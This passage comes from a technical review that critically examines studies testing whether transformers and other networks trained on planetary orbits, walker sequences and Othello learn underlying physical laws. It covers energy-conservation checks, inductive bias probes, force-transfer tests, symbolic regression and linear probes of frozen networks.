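Conservation laws offer a stricter way to read a forecast. The energy of a planet, per unit of its mass, is

E = v²/2 − GM/r

where the first term comes from its speed and the second from the star's pull. A planet speeds up as it falls towards the star and slows as it climbs away, and the two terms compensate exactly. If E creeps upwards along a generated trajectory, the planet is moving onto a wider and slower orbit that no force has pushed it to.

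Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Is Not Physics*, ran this check on a projectile, a pendulum and a weight on a spring. Their forecaster was a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in stages, as image generators do. Given the current position and velocity, it generated the change over the next time step. To help it conserve energy, they gave it a learned conserved quantity as an input and nudged each new state back towards the starting energy, which a second network estimated.

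| System | Squared rollout error | Energy spread, true | Energy spread, generated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projectile | 0.0018 | 0.000015 | 0.11 | 7,500 |
| Pendulum | 0.00034 | 0.00000063 | 0.023 | 36,000 |
| Spring | 0.0064 | 0.0000011 | 0.025 | 23,000 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the energy along a trajectory. Bukowski and colleagues correctly conclude that low rollout error doesn't guarantee conservation, but the ratios of generated to true spread exaggerate the failure. The true energy is constant, so the true spread consists of numerical error in the simulated data. A more precise simulator would increase the ratio without any change in the network. The pendulum's generated spread of 0.023 is under 0.2% of the range of energies in the data. A spread that size isn't surprising given the rollout error. If that error is in the pendulum's own units, it is typically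 0.018, and an error of 0.018 in the angle, halfway up a wide swing, changes the energy by 0.13.

One point against the model is that the trajectories last only about half a swing, so the drift had little time to build up. Each condition also had only one training run. The result transfers poorly to the orbital debate because this forecaster is a small network without tokens or attention, it sees only the current state, and its random sampling changes the energy slightly at every step.

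Energy drift doesn't show that a model has the wrong law. Take a planet on a circular orbit, in units where GM, the radius and the speed are all 1, so its energy E is −0.5. Suppose a predictor uses Newton's law exactly but updates the position with the old velocity and the velocity with the old acceleration. After one step of 0.1 time units, the planet's distance and speed are both 1.005 and E is −0.490, an error of 2% in about a sixtieth of an orbit. The rule that gets the next position from the last two uses the same law, but its energy error goes up and down without accumulating.

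Learned models can behave like this too. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) examines DreamerV3, a recurrent network, trained on videos of pendulums. The network contains an energy-like quantity that stays nearly constant while the network receives real frames but drifts when it runs on its own predictions. Correcting the drift improved the forecasts of all three networks trained on undamped pendulums. The improvement was measured on the same trajectories used to find the quantity, so it may be overstated, but the result is consistent with a model that has learned something correct and loses it as errors accumulate.

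The length of the test also matters, because a short test can favor a model that does worse over a longer run. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models*, compared several networks, none of them a next-token transformer, on three bodies under gravity. One learned an energy function and derived the motion from it with a stepping scheme that nearly conserves the learned energy. Another, a neural ODE, learned the rates of change directly. After 100 steps, the error in the true energy was 8% for the neural ODE and 40% for the energy-based network. By 2,000 steps, the neural ODE's error was more than 10,000 times the starting energy, while the energy-based network's was 7.1 times. The energy-based network was still inaccurate because its learned energy was not quite the true one, but its error had stayed bounded.

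Steady energy is equally weak evidence that a model has the right law. When Wang and colleagues switched gravity from attraction to repulsion, which the training data never included, the network with the steadier energy still predicted motion closer to attraction. A model can also keep a planet's energy steady without computing any force. The energy of an orbit is −GM/2a, where a is the semi-major axis, so a Keplerian predictor that keeps to one ellipse conserves energy exactly and would beat most Newtonian predictors on this test.

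The test does catch a model that fits the shape of an orbit but gets the timing wrong. If a model predicted constant speed along an ellipse with an eccentricity of 0.44, the planet's energy would swing by about twice its total energy, but the position errors would also reveal the mistake. Position errors would reveal slow drift too. For a planet 10 AU from a star like the Sun, a 1% error in energy changes the period by 1.5%, which puts the planet about 1.5 AU out of place after fifty years. If the transformer's 100 steps do cover fifty years, its error of 0.031 AU allows an energy error of only a few hundredths of a percent on such an orbit.

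The energy of a tokenised forecast would be hard to measure directly, because the speed has to be calculated from positions that have been rounded to bins. With weekly observations at 1 AU, this rounding alone makes the speed uncertain by about 5% and the energy by about 10%. At 10 AU the energy is uncertain by about 30%. Even a perfect forecast would therefore appear to violate conservation of energy from week to week. A fair test would round the true orbit to the same bins and compare its energy over time with the forecast's, or estimate the speed from many positions at once.

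## Transfer tests: asking the forecaster for forces

A network can forecast accurately whether it has learned the laws of motion or only the trajectories, so Vafa and colleagues tested whether theirs could transfer what it had learned to new tasks. They used a general test, the inductive bias probe, and a more concrete one in which the network had to output gravitational forces. The network did badly on both, but some details of the tests make it hard to tell why.

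### How the inductive bias probe works

The probe rests on the no-free-lunch theorem. Roughly, if any function at all could have produced the data, no learning method does better on average than any other. A method that learns well from a few examples must therefore favour some functions over others. A world model also favours certain functions, namely those whose output depends only on the state of the system. The probe checks whether the network favours the same ones, in four steps:

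1. Choose the state that the network ought to be using. For a planet and its star, this is their relative position, their relative velocity and their masses.
2. Invent many small datasets. In each one, a randomly chosen rule turns the state into an answer.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the pretrained network on each dataset.
4. Give all the copies the same new inputs and compare their answers for pairs of inputs.

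The test looks at the pattern of answers across copies rather than their accuracy, because a few examples usually fit several rules. Whichever rule a copy has learned, it should give the same answer for two inputs in the same state, but often different answers for two inputs in different states.

When there are finitely many states and every answer is 0 or 1, two measures capture this pattern:

Respecting state = P(same answer | same state)

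Distinguishing state = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

In a simple example, a walker on two squares starts on square 1 and records each move as R (right), L (left) or S (stay). The records R and RLR both end on square 2, and S and RL both end on square 1. Each dataset randomly labels each square 0 or 1, so there are four equally likely labellings. Every copy of a network trains only on R and S, then predicts the labels of all four records. The table compares a network that tracks the square with one that relies on the first move.

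| Labels of squares 2 and 1 | Tracks the square: R, RLR, S, RL | Goes by first move: R, RLR, S, RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The network that tracks the square always gives the same answer for sequences that end on the same square, so it scores 1 for respecting state. It scores 0.5 for distinguishing state, the maximum for a correct network here, because half of the labellings give both squares the same label. The network that relies on the first move treats RL like R, although they end on different squares. It scores 0.75 for respecting state and 0.25 for distinguishing it.

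Neither measure is much use alone. A network that always answers 0 respects state perfectly but never distinguishes one state from another. A network that answers at random scores 0.5 for distinguishing states, the same as the correct network, but only 0.5 for respecting state. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

Planets have a continuous range of states, so two orbits almost never share one exactly. The general version of the probe replaces "same answer" with a graded measure, extrapolative predictability:

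Î(x₁, x₂) = −min over h of the average of ℓ(h(m(x₁)), m(x₂))

Here m(x) is a fine-tuned copy's answer for input x, the average is over all the copies, ℓ is a measure of error, and h is any function from a permitted set that converts one answer into a guess at the other. In the orbital test, the only permitted h leaves the answer unchanged, and ℓ is the squared error, so Î is minus the average squared difference between a copy's two answers. If three copies answer 0.3, 1.1 and −0.5 for one orbit and 0.4, 1.0 and −0.6 for another, each copy's answers differ by 0.1 and Î is −0.01. A value near zero means that a copy's answers for the two orbits are usually almost the same.

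How close to zero it should be depends on how similar the two states are. To calibrate the measure, Vafa and colleagues fit a simple model, the "oracle", to the same small datasets, but give it the true state instead of the orbit. They sort pairs of inputs by the oracle's predictability, I*, and average the network's Î within each range of I*. If the network extrapolates as the oracle does, a graph of Î against I* follows the diagonal.

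### The orbital network against the oracle

For the orbits, Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets of 100 examples each. Each example pairs an orbit with a weighted sum of the six components of its state at one moment. For each dataset, they drew 50 random sets of weights and kept the one that best preserved the distances between states, so that similar states would get similar sums. They fine-tuned a copy of the transformer on each dataset and compared its answers with the oracle's on 2,000 new inputs.

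The agreement was poor. The copies gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in very similar states. The choice of oracle, either a linear model or a small neural network with two layers of five units, made little difference.

The linear oracle has a considerable advantage because it has only six weights and perhaps an offset to fit, and 100 examples determine them exactly, since the answers are weighted sums of the state. The transformer has 109 million weights to adjust, and nothing in its input identifies the six relevant numbers. The test is partly meant to measure this difference, because a network already organised around those numbers would also need few examples. But the gap between the two combines the transformer's lack of the right state with the ordinary difficulty of fine-tuning a large network on 100 examples. A transformer without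 pretraining would have been a useful third comparison, as it was in the same paper's board game experiments.

The oracle also receives the planet's mass, which cannot be inferred from a light planet's orbit. How much this matters depends on how the inputs are scaled. In AU, years and solar masses, the planet's mass never exceeds 0.001, while its coordinates run to tens of AU, so the mass contributes almost nothing to the weighted sum. With the simulator's ranges and random weights, about 98% of the variation in the answers would come from the planet's two coordinates. If Vafa and colleagues instead gave all six components the same spread, about a sixth of the variation would come from the mass, which the transformer had no way to infer.

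In the unscaled case, the hidden mass can't explain a failure, but the test also shows little about whether the network learned Newton's laws. The network would mostly be outputting the planet's position along a tilted axis, and a Keplerian predictor has that information too.

### Forces in the solar system

The force test is more obviously connected to Newton. Vafa and colleagues took the orbits of the solar system's eight planets and labelled a random 1% of the moments with the true force vector, giving five to ten labels per planet. They fine-tuned the transformer on these labels for 10,000 steps, tried a range of learning rates, and kept the version with the lowest error on held-out data. The transformer then had to predict the forces at all the other moments.

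The predicted forces had the wrong magnitudes and directions. For each new moment, an oracle found the two labelled moments with the most similar true states and averaged their forces. This simple method did well on the same task, so the labels were sufficient for a learner that compared moments in the right way.

This failure is stranger than it first looks, because the network could have gotten most of the answer right just by predicting an arrow that points at the Sun. Rescaling the forces removes the masses and leaves an arrow from the planet toward the Sun that is slightly shorter when the planet is farther away. Its length stays between 0.94 and 1 for the Earth, and never falls below 0.43 even for Mercury, which has the most stretched orbit of the eight planets.

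The network had the information to do this, since its input includes the positions of the planet and the Sun, and it can forecast the planet's next position to within about a bin. A network that had learned only Kepler's ellipses should also be able to do the task, because the Sun is at a known focus of each ellipse. The result therefore can't distinguish a Keplerian network from a Newtonian one. It shows that this network, fine-tuned in this way, did not learn a simple geometric rule from a handful of labels. Its internal representation of space may be too irregular for so few labels to determine a direction, or the fine-tuning may have damaged that representation.

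The failure seems repeatable. Internò and colleagues reran the force test on 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, and the fine-tuned network's predictions had an average correlation of 0.05 with the true forces, though the correlation varied a lot from set to set. They blame the fine-tuning, and note that every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass.

### Five samples and five laws

To find out what law the network's forces followed, if any, Vafa and colleagues used a larger collection of one-planet systems. They fine-tuned the transformer to output the size of the force, unscaled this time, on about 9,000 systems and tested it on 1,000 more, with two labelled moments per system in the training data. They then ran PySR, a symbolic regression program, on the predictions, using the planet's mass m₁, the star's mass m₂ and the distance r as variables. They did this for five random samples,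 which they call galaxies. The correct formula is m₁m₂/r².

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor | Behaviour of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) | apart from the sine term, grows with distance and shrinks as the star gets heavier |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) | practically constant at 0.54 |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | flickers between 0.54 and 1 as the planet's mass changes |
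| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | changes sign about every 3 AU |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) | depends only on the star's mass and stays between 0.54 and 1 |

The last column assumes masses in solar masses and distances in AU, the simulator's units. The oracle's predictions gave Newton's law for every sample.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The formulas are certainly not physics, but the table doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance at all, and the value of each of these three never varies by more than a factor of two, whereas the strongest true forces in such systems are about two billion times the weakest. One would expect formulas like these if the search had found almost no pattern in the predictions and had returned a complicated expression for a constant, plus some noise.

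The paper's main text describes one fine-tuned network applied to all five samples, but a table caption implies separate fine-tuning for each. If it was one network, it computed one function of the orbit, and five different formulas would mean that none of them describes it well, since a good summary should come out roughly the same for five random samples of similar systems. If there were five rounds of fine-tuning, the variety is more interesting, because it would suggest that pretraining had not strongly biased the network toward any one force law.

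The oracle's success shows that the program can find Newton's law in good predictions, but not that it could do so in mediocre ones. An easy check would be to add errors as large as the transformer's to the true forces and run the same search. If the program still returned m₁m₂/r², the five strange formulas would be much stronger evidence. It would also help to know how well Newton's formula fits the transformer's predictions, compared with the formula the program returned.

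The scale of the forces may also have caused trouble. If the fine-tuning minimised the squared error of the unscaled forces, a few systems would have dominated it, because the forces are by far the strongest on heavy planets close to their stars. With the simulator's ranges and circular orbits, only 0.4% of systems, fewer than forty out of 9,000, have a planet that is within 1 AU of its star and heavier than a ten-thousandth of a solar mass, but they account for about 96% of the total squared force. A network could remove most of its error by fitting those systems and predicting nearly the same small number for all the others, and symbolic regression would then find a constant. The nearest-neighbour oracle avoids this problem because it copies labels rather than minimising an error. Training on the logarithm of the force would have removed the problem for the transformer too.

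### Two bodies of similar mass

Hidden masses might explain the transformer's poor performance. Vafa and colleagues largely ruled this out by pretraining another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses.

They also made the probe easier. In the original version, each copy of the network had to give answers for orbits that were not in its fine-tuning data. In the easier version, it received labels for two moments in each trajectory and had to fill in the rest, so the labels could supply any constant that the network had failed to infer.

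The agreement with the oracle was still poor. Symbolic regression on the predicted forces gave

F ∝ m₁ e^(−r)

This is the most sensible of the wrong laws, since the force grows with one of the masses and weakens with distance. But it weakens far too quickly. Between 10 and 20 AU, Newton's force falls by a factor of 4, while this one falls by a factor of about 22,000. It also leaves out the second mass, so swapping the labels of the two bodies would change the force between them.

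This variant does not address the other objections. The network still read tokens, it was still fine-tuned on few labels per system, and a program that always returns some formula still summarised its predictions.

Even with these caveats, the orbital transformer did not readily reuse the Newtonian state when given a new task and a few examples. That matters to anyone who hopes to train a network on raw observations and then adapt it to other questions in the same science with little further training. This finding is weaker than the claim that the network contains no Newtonian mechanics, and much weaker than some accounts of the result. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study*, for example, concludes that AI models are "inherently ill-equipped" to recover world models, although it also points out that the orbital transformer is about ten thousand times smaller than the largest language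 models. Vafa described the aim to MIT more modestly, as asking whether such models have moved from predictions to world models "so far", rather than whether they are capable of it.

### A row of squares and a board game

Vafa and colleagues ran the same probe on two systems with finitely many states, where the measures are easier to interpret. One is a longer version of the walker's row, with up to five squares, and its hidden state is the walker's square. The other is Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and its hidden state is the arrangement of the discs. The networks saw only the sequence of moves and had to predict the next one.

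In Othello, a network could appear to respect state by detecting that two games contain the same moves in a different order. To prevent this, the test used 210 openings that all consist of the same ten moves in different orders, so detecting a reordering doesn't help.

The comparison included LSTMs, Mamba-2 and transformers. An LSTM is an older design that reads one item at a time and keeps a running summary. Mamba-2 is a recent design that also keeps a running summary, while a transformer looks back over the whole sequence. The table gives scores for the five-square row and for Othello, with and without pretraining on next-token prediction.

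| Network | Row: respects state | Row: distinguishes state | Othello: respects state | Othello: distinguishes state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no pretraining | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| LSTM, no pretraining | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Mamba-2, no pretraining | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
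| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The pretrained networks did well on rows of two or three squares, but their scores fell as the rows got longer. The transformer was consistently the weakest of them, perhaps because the others keep a running summary, which is a natural way to track a position.

All the pretrained networks passed the usual test of next-token prediction. On the five-square row, the move they predicted as most likely was always legal. This is a very weak test, because a network that always predicted staying put would also score 100%. In Othello, where the legal moves depend on the discs, about 90% of the top predictions were legal, though another version of the paper puts the figure above 99%.

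If the networks don't group inputs by state, Vafa and colleagues suggest they may group them by the set of legal next moves. On a row of five squares, the walker can move either way from squares 2, 3 and 4, but cannot go left from square 1 or right from square 5. Grouping squares by their legal moves reduces five states to three. Vafa and colleagues call this a next-token coarsening of the state.

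To test the idea, they split the measure for distinguishing state in two. One part covers pairs of different states that have the same legal moves, and the other covers pairs whose legal moves differ. For the transformer, the scores were 0.63 and 0.71 on the row, and 0.45 and 0.59 on Othello. The network was therefore more likely to confuse two states when they allowed the same moves. The other networks showed the same pattern with one exception, the LSTM on Othello, which scored 0.447 and 0.448. (The paper nevertheless calls the difference significant for every model.)

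Vafa and colleagues found similar evidence in Othello. When they fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got some of the discs wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the true one.

A network that merged these states completely would forecast badly in the long run, because one step to the right reaches the end of the row from square 4 but not from square 2. Something similar could happen with planets, though Vafa and colleagues did not look for it. Two planets that are 10 AU from their stars and have the same recent path will almost always fall in the same bin a week later, even if one star has one solar mass and the other has two. The difference in mass changes the token the network must predict only over a longer stretch. Training on weekly positions may therefore do little to make the star's mass prominent at any single step, even if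 the network's predictions eventually depend on it.

The Othello experiments also include a direct test of transfer. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the networks to answer three questions about the board, and pretraining helped with all of them. The transformer's accuracy changed as follows:

| Question about the board | No pretraining | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs? | 79.8% | 88.9% |
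| Does black have more discs in the top half or the bottom half? | 88.0% | 92.4% |
| Does black hold more of the edge squares? | 96.8% | 98.3% |

The gains are larger in another version of the paper, where the first accuracy rises from 75% to 96%. The pretrained transformer had therefore learned something useful about the board, although pretraining lowered both of its scores on the Othello probe.

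This conflict extends to the other networks. Vafa and colleagues combine the two measures into a ratio, the score for respecting state divided by one minus the score for distinguishing it, so a higher ratio is better. They report that networks with better scores transfer better, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.76, but omit the signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores of all ten networks, five pretrained and five not, gives about the same sizes with a minus sign. For accuracy on the three questions, where the published sizes are 0.44, 0.75 and 0.54, all three correlations are negative, so networks with higher ratios tended to transfer worse.

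The negative correlations come partly from the networks without pretraining, which score high for distinguishing states because their answers are scattered, but transfer badly. The correlations remain negative among just the five pretrained networks, although five is too few to establish much. So, at least on Othello, a low probe score is not a reliable sign that a network has nothing useful to transfer. This also weakens the orbital result, because the general form of the probe follows the same logic.

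### Language models that already know the law

Vafa and colleagues also tried a version of the force test on three large language models of 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They did not fine-tune these models, but put the data in the prompt and had the models predict forces from it. Symbolic regression on the answers again failed to give Newton's law. (The Algorithmic Bridge reports that the models also predicted the trajectories accurately, but the experiment covered only forces.)

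This result is now mostly of historical interest as evidence about language models, because all three companies have since released much stronger ones, but it is more useful as evidence about the test. Any of the three models could have written out Newton's law of gravitation and used it to solve a textbook problem, yet their numbers didn't follow it. A model can therefore fail this kind of transfer test even if it has the knowledge, because it doesn't connect that knowledge with the task or because it guesses numbers it should calculate. The same could happen to a small transformer, whose knowledge, if it has any, is harder to observe.

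Nobody appears to have repeated this test on the language models of 2026. Newer work instead asks models to act as agents and look for an unfamiliar law. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) places agents in simulated rooms with movable balls. One room has ordinary physics as a control, and fourteen others each have one altered law.

*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) is closer to the orbital problem. Its agents study the motion of bodies in invented worlds and write the force law as a computer program. In one sample run, gravity weakened in proportion to the distance instead of its square, and a steady northward push acted on everything. The agent found the gravity law by measuring the pull on a probe over a short time, checked it against a circular orbit, and explained it by the way a field spreads out in two dimensions. But it missed the northward push, and the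 judge gave its explanation 4 out of 10.

An agent like this can reason in words, run experiments and write code, and it was trained on text that discusses gravity. Its successes and mistakes are therefore poor evidence about what a network learns from next-token prediction on trajectories alone.

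## Probes of the frozen network

Internò and colleagues attribute the orbital network's inaccurate forces to damage from fine-tuning, so in their February 2026 replication they also read the force from the network before changing any of its weights. In unfamiliar systems, these readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.05 after fine-tuning.

### One map for every moment

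The replication uses a transformer of the same size as the original, again pretrained on 10 million simulated systems. At each step of an orbit, each layer produces 768 activations. The linear probe uses one weighted sum of these activations, plus a constant, for each of the two components of the force, so it has only 1,538 adjustable numbers. Internò and colleagues fitted these numbers on 10,000 trajectories by ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a penalty on large weights. They chose the force at the next moment as the target because they expected the activations to contain the update the network was about to make.

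A probe's weights must be the same at every time step. The force on a planet changes direction as the planet orbits its star, and a probe whose weights could change with time might track that direction on its own. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every orbit in a dataset starts at the same point and takes fifty steps. A probe with separate weights for each step could store fifty directions and output the right one each time, whatever the network's activations were. With fixed weights, the probe has to get the direction from the activations.

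### What the error bound guarantees

Internò and colleagues support the method with a three-part mathematical bound on the probe's error. The first part grows with the network's forecasting error. The second grows with how widely the positions are spread and with the curvature of the target, meaning how quickly its slope changes from place to place. The third depends on the length of the time step.

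The derivation assumes that the network predicts the next state by adding a correction to the current one, and that the correction is zero when the activations are zero. It also assumes that the target varies smoothly with the state. The replication seems to have kept the original's tokens. If so, the orbital transformer fits the first assumption badly, because it outputs probabilities for thousands of bins rather than a correction to the current state. Gravity is smooth away from the star but curves very sharply near it. The bound also applies to the change in the target from one step to the next, while the fitted probe outputs the target itself.

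Even when the assumptions hold, the bound can be too loose to be useful. It comes from one linear probe, which multiplies the planet's movement by the average slope of the force law. On a circular orbit with GM and the radius both equal to 1, the force is minus the position, so when the planet moves by a small step Δx, the force changes by −Δx. But the average slope around the circle is +½, because it includes the effect of moving towards or away from the star, which this planet never does. Even if the network forecasts perfectly, the probe therefore predicts a change of +½Δx, in the wrong direction. Its squared error is 2.25 times that of a probe that always predicts no change. A better linear probe gets this orbit exactly right, so the bound still holds, but it gives no reason to expect linear probes to succeed with gravity.

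Internò and colleagues also infer from the bound that a probe will fail if the network forecasts badly. An upper bound can't show this, because it limits how large the error can be but doesn't prevent the error from being small.

### The scores

The main comparison uses 50 test sets that Internò and colleagues describe as out of distribution, meaning that the training data did not cover their conditions. Their general examples include a different star mass, gravitational constant or starting velocity, but they don't list the settings for the orbits. Their table of experimental settings also lists five "galaxies" instead of 50 test sets. The table below gives the average size of the error as a percentage of the true value.

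| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed linear map from the frozen network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Separate linear map for each time step | 0.96 | 12.1% |
| Small neural network as the probe | 0.88 | 22.5% |
| Linear map from the raw inputs | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Fine-tuning of the last layer only | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning of the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The small neural network does about as well as the linear map, although it has far more adjustable weights. A weighted sum can therefore recover most of whatever information about force this layer contains.

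The best layer is block 9, the tenth of twelve counting from zero. The nonlinear probe does better than the linear one in the early blocks, but the difference disappears with depth. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* found a similar pattern in large video networks, where a moving object's speed and acceleration can be read from early layers but its direction only from an intermediate depth. Internò and colleagues chose block 9 by its scores on the same 50 test sets, which makes the headline figure too favourable, though probably only slightly, since there were only twelve blocks to choose from.

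Internò and colleagues also tested the probe on the planets of the solar system. The correlation was above 0.85 for most of them, but only about 0.4 for Venus, with an average error of more than 50%. For Uranus, the correlation was about 0.8 but the error was about 70%, so the readings followed the right pattern at the wrong scale. They suggest that the scale drifts at the outer edge of the solar system, away from the training distribution. That is unlikely, since Uranus is 19 AU from the Sun, close to the middle of the training orbits' range of 0.3 to 42 AU. Vafa and colleagues chose the training ranges to include the solar system.

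A high correlation on a single planet's orbit is also easy to get. On a nearly circular orbit, the force is almost exactly proportional to the planet's position relative to the Sun, with the sign reversed. The reversed position alone has a correlation with the force of 0.95 for Mercury and at least 0.99 for each of the other seven planets. The frozen network's scores for single planets are therefore no evidence that it encodes how gravity changes with distance. The test sets can provide that evidence only if they pool orbits of different sizes.

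### How much is in a correlation of 0.91

Squaring 0.91 gives 0.83, so the readings account for about 83% of the variation in the true forces after the best possible correction of their scale and offset. The typical remaining error is about 40% of the spread in the forces.

The force this probe reads is much less precise than the network's forecasts. For a planet 10 AU from a star like the Sun, gravity shifts the next position by 6.9 bins over six months. A 24.5% error in the force would misplace the planet by 1.7 bins after one step, whereas the original transformer's typical error was about one bin or less. If the network computes its forecasts from a force, it must contain a more accurate version than the one this probe reads. Alternatively, it may forecast in another way, and the force may be a by-product.

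The score also depends on how Internò and colleagues scaled the forces. The original force-vector test rescales each sequence's forces so that the largest has length one. With the simulator's mix of eccentricities, an arrow of constant length that always points at the star has a correlation of about 0.9 with these rescaled forces. If the replication used the same targets, a probe could score 0.91 without any information about the inverse-square law. The probe would still need the planet's direction separately from its distance. A linear map can't get that direction from the raw positions of orbits of different sizes, but a Keplerian network would also represent it.

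The formulas that Internò and colleagues recovered from the probe suggest that they did rescale the forces. They ran symbolic regression on the probe's readings and published three of the seven candidate formulas:

| Formula for the size of the force | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 1/(1/r + 1.16) | grows with distance and levels off at 0.86 |
| sin(sin(sin(0.07r) + 0.48)) | grows until about 22 AU, then shrinks |
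| 0.1/r² + a sine term | contains the inverse square, plus a remainder |

If distances are in AU, as the second row assumes, the first two formulas stay between about 0.55 and 0.85 from 2 AU outwards. Unscaled forces in these systems differ by factors of up to two billion, so formulas that vary so little could hardly describe them. The formulas would fit rescaled forces much better, but the rescaled force depends on each planet's closest approach to its own star, so symbolic regression would have had no universal law to find.

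Internò and colleagues prefer the third formula, but they overstate the result when they describe it as recovering the inverse-square law. The formula lacks the product of the two masses, and its sine term could outweigh the inverse-square term, 0.1/r², which is only 0.001 at 10 AU, over most of the range. In two formulas fitted to the same readings, the force grows with distance where training data are plentiful, so the inverse-square term may contribute very little to the fit. Fitting a constant times a power of the distance to the readings and reporting the exponent would be more informative.

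### Controls for a linear probe

A good probe score can come from the network's training, from information in its inputs, or from the probe's flexibility. Researchers use different controls to rule out the last two.

The raw-input baseline fits the same kind of map directly to the network's input data. If it does as well as the probe, the network has added nothing. Internò and colleagues ran this baseline, and the rise from 0.45 for the baseline to 0.91 for the probe is the best evidence in the paper that the network has reorganised its inputs. The strength of this evidence depends on the exact inputs. A map from the planet's position relative to its star would score about 0.7 on rescaled forces across the simulator's whole range, so 0.45 looks low.

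The same baseline has a clear problem in the paper's fluid experiments, which test four other kinds of network on simulations of a turbulent layer of gas, the outer layers of a red supergiant star, and a supernova. The target is the total internal energy, which in the gas layer is 1.5 times the pressure summed over the whole space. Pressure is one of the network's inputs, so the baseline, a linear map from the raw inputs, should be nearly perfect there. Its correlation is only 0.32, compared with 0.83 for the probe. The probe applies one small set of weights at every location and sums the results. The baseline has a separate weight for every input at every location, tens of thousands in all, and the probe's training set has only nine simulations. The gap therefore probably reflects overfitting by the baseline rather than physics learned by the network.

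An untrained-network baseline fits the probe to a network of the same design with random weights. This baseline matters because a probe can succeed even on a random network, which mixes its inputs in so many ways that a weighted sum can often pick out the desired quantity. Herbert Jaeger's echo state networks of 2001, which Internò and colleagues cite as a model for their fixed measuring instrument, use this effect by combining a random network with a trained linear readout. Internò and colleagues report no untrained-network baseline for the orbits.

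The orbital probe might well pass this control. If the untrained network takes tokens as input, its 768 activations are too few for a linear probe to set a value for each of the 7,000 bins per coordinate independently, so the probe would probably predict forces badly. An untrained network that takes continuous coordinates would be a much stronger baseline. Either experiment takes little compute because it needs no pretraining.

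A control task checks whether the probe is powerful enough to learn an answer by itself. Hewitt and Liang introduced the idea in 2019 for networks trained on text. They gave each word a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict it. The labels have no connection to language, so a probe that predicts them well has memorised them, which makes its success on a real task less convincing.

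*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) uses a related control for physical quantities. It trains a small neural network on the true state of a system, with the target values shuffled so that each state is paired with the wrong one. This network's error is set to 100%, and a probe must have a lower error to show that a model's activations contain the quantity. Because the control never uses the model's activations, it mainly measures how well one can predict the quantity by knowing its usual range of values.

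Internò and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang and describe their controls as strict, but their orbital results include no task with random or shuffled labels. This gap is less serious than the lack of an untrained network for comparison, because a linear probe with 1,538 parameters can't memorise 10,000 trajectories, and the test orbits are new. The control matters more for the nonlinear probe, which has around 195,000 parameters.

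### How fine-tuning might have done the damage

To find out why the fine-tuned network failed, Internò and colleagues compared it with the pretrained one layer by layer. Fine-tuning changed the weights of the first five blocks by less than 2% and those of blocks 5 to 10 by about 10%. They then used centred kernel alignment to measure how similarly each layer arranged the same orbits before and after fine-tuning. The score is 1 if the two arrangements differ only by rotation and overall scale. It stayed close to 1 in the early blocks but fell below 0.2 in the deep ones.

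If fine-tuning adds one strong new signal to a layer, the similarity score can fall sharply even though every old quantity is still readable. Internò and colleagues therefore also looked at individual neurons. They took the fifth of neurons whose weights had changed most and found the one that best tracked each physical quantity before and after fine-tuning. The best correlation fell by about 0.15 for the planet's speed and its distance from the star, and hardly changed for mass.

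They describe this as erasure, and argue that the fine-tuned network could no longer express an inverse-square law because it had lost its representation of the distance. A drop of 0.15 is too small to support that conclusion. It would lower a correlation of 0.8 to 0.65, and it was measured in single neurons from the most altered fifth. The distance could still be readable from the other neurons, or from several neurons together. A more direct test would fit a new linear probe to block 9 of the fine-tuned network. If that probe still predicted the force well, it would show that the network still encodes the force but fails to use it in its output.

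Fine-tuning only the last layer leaves block 9 exactly as it was after pretraining, but the correlation is 0.65 instead of 0.91, so damage to block 9 can't explain this part of the gap. The force may be harder to read from the final layer because that layer has to prepare the probabilities for the next token, or the output may have been trained less well. Damage to the deeper blocks could explain at most the further fall from 0.65 to 0.05.

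The replication may also have used a higher learning rate for fine-tuning than the original experiment. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Vafa and colleagues tried rates from 0.000001 to 0.0005 for the force-vector test and chose 0.0002. Internò and colleagues list a rate of 0.001 for adaptation, five times as high. If they used that rate for the whole network, some of the damage they measured may not have occurred in the original experiment.

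### Which fine-tuning data had a single star

Internò and colleagues attribute the damage to narrow fine-tuning data. The stars' masses vary widely in the pretraining set, but every star in the fine-tuning set has one solar mass. They argue that such data made the network more likely to replace its general physics with a shortcut.

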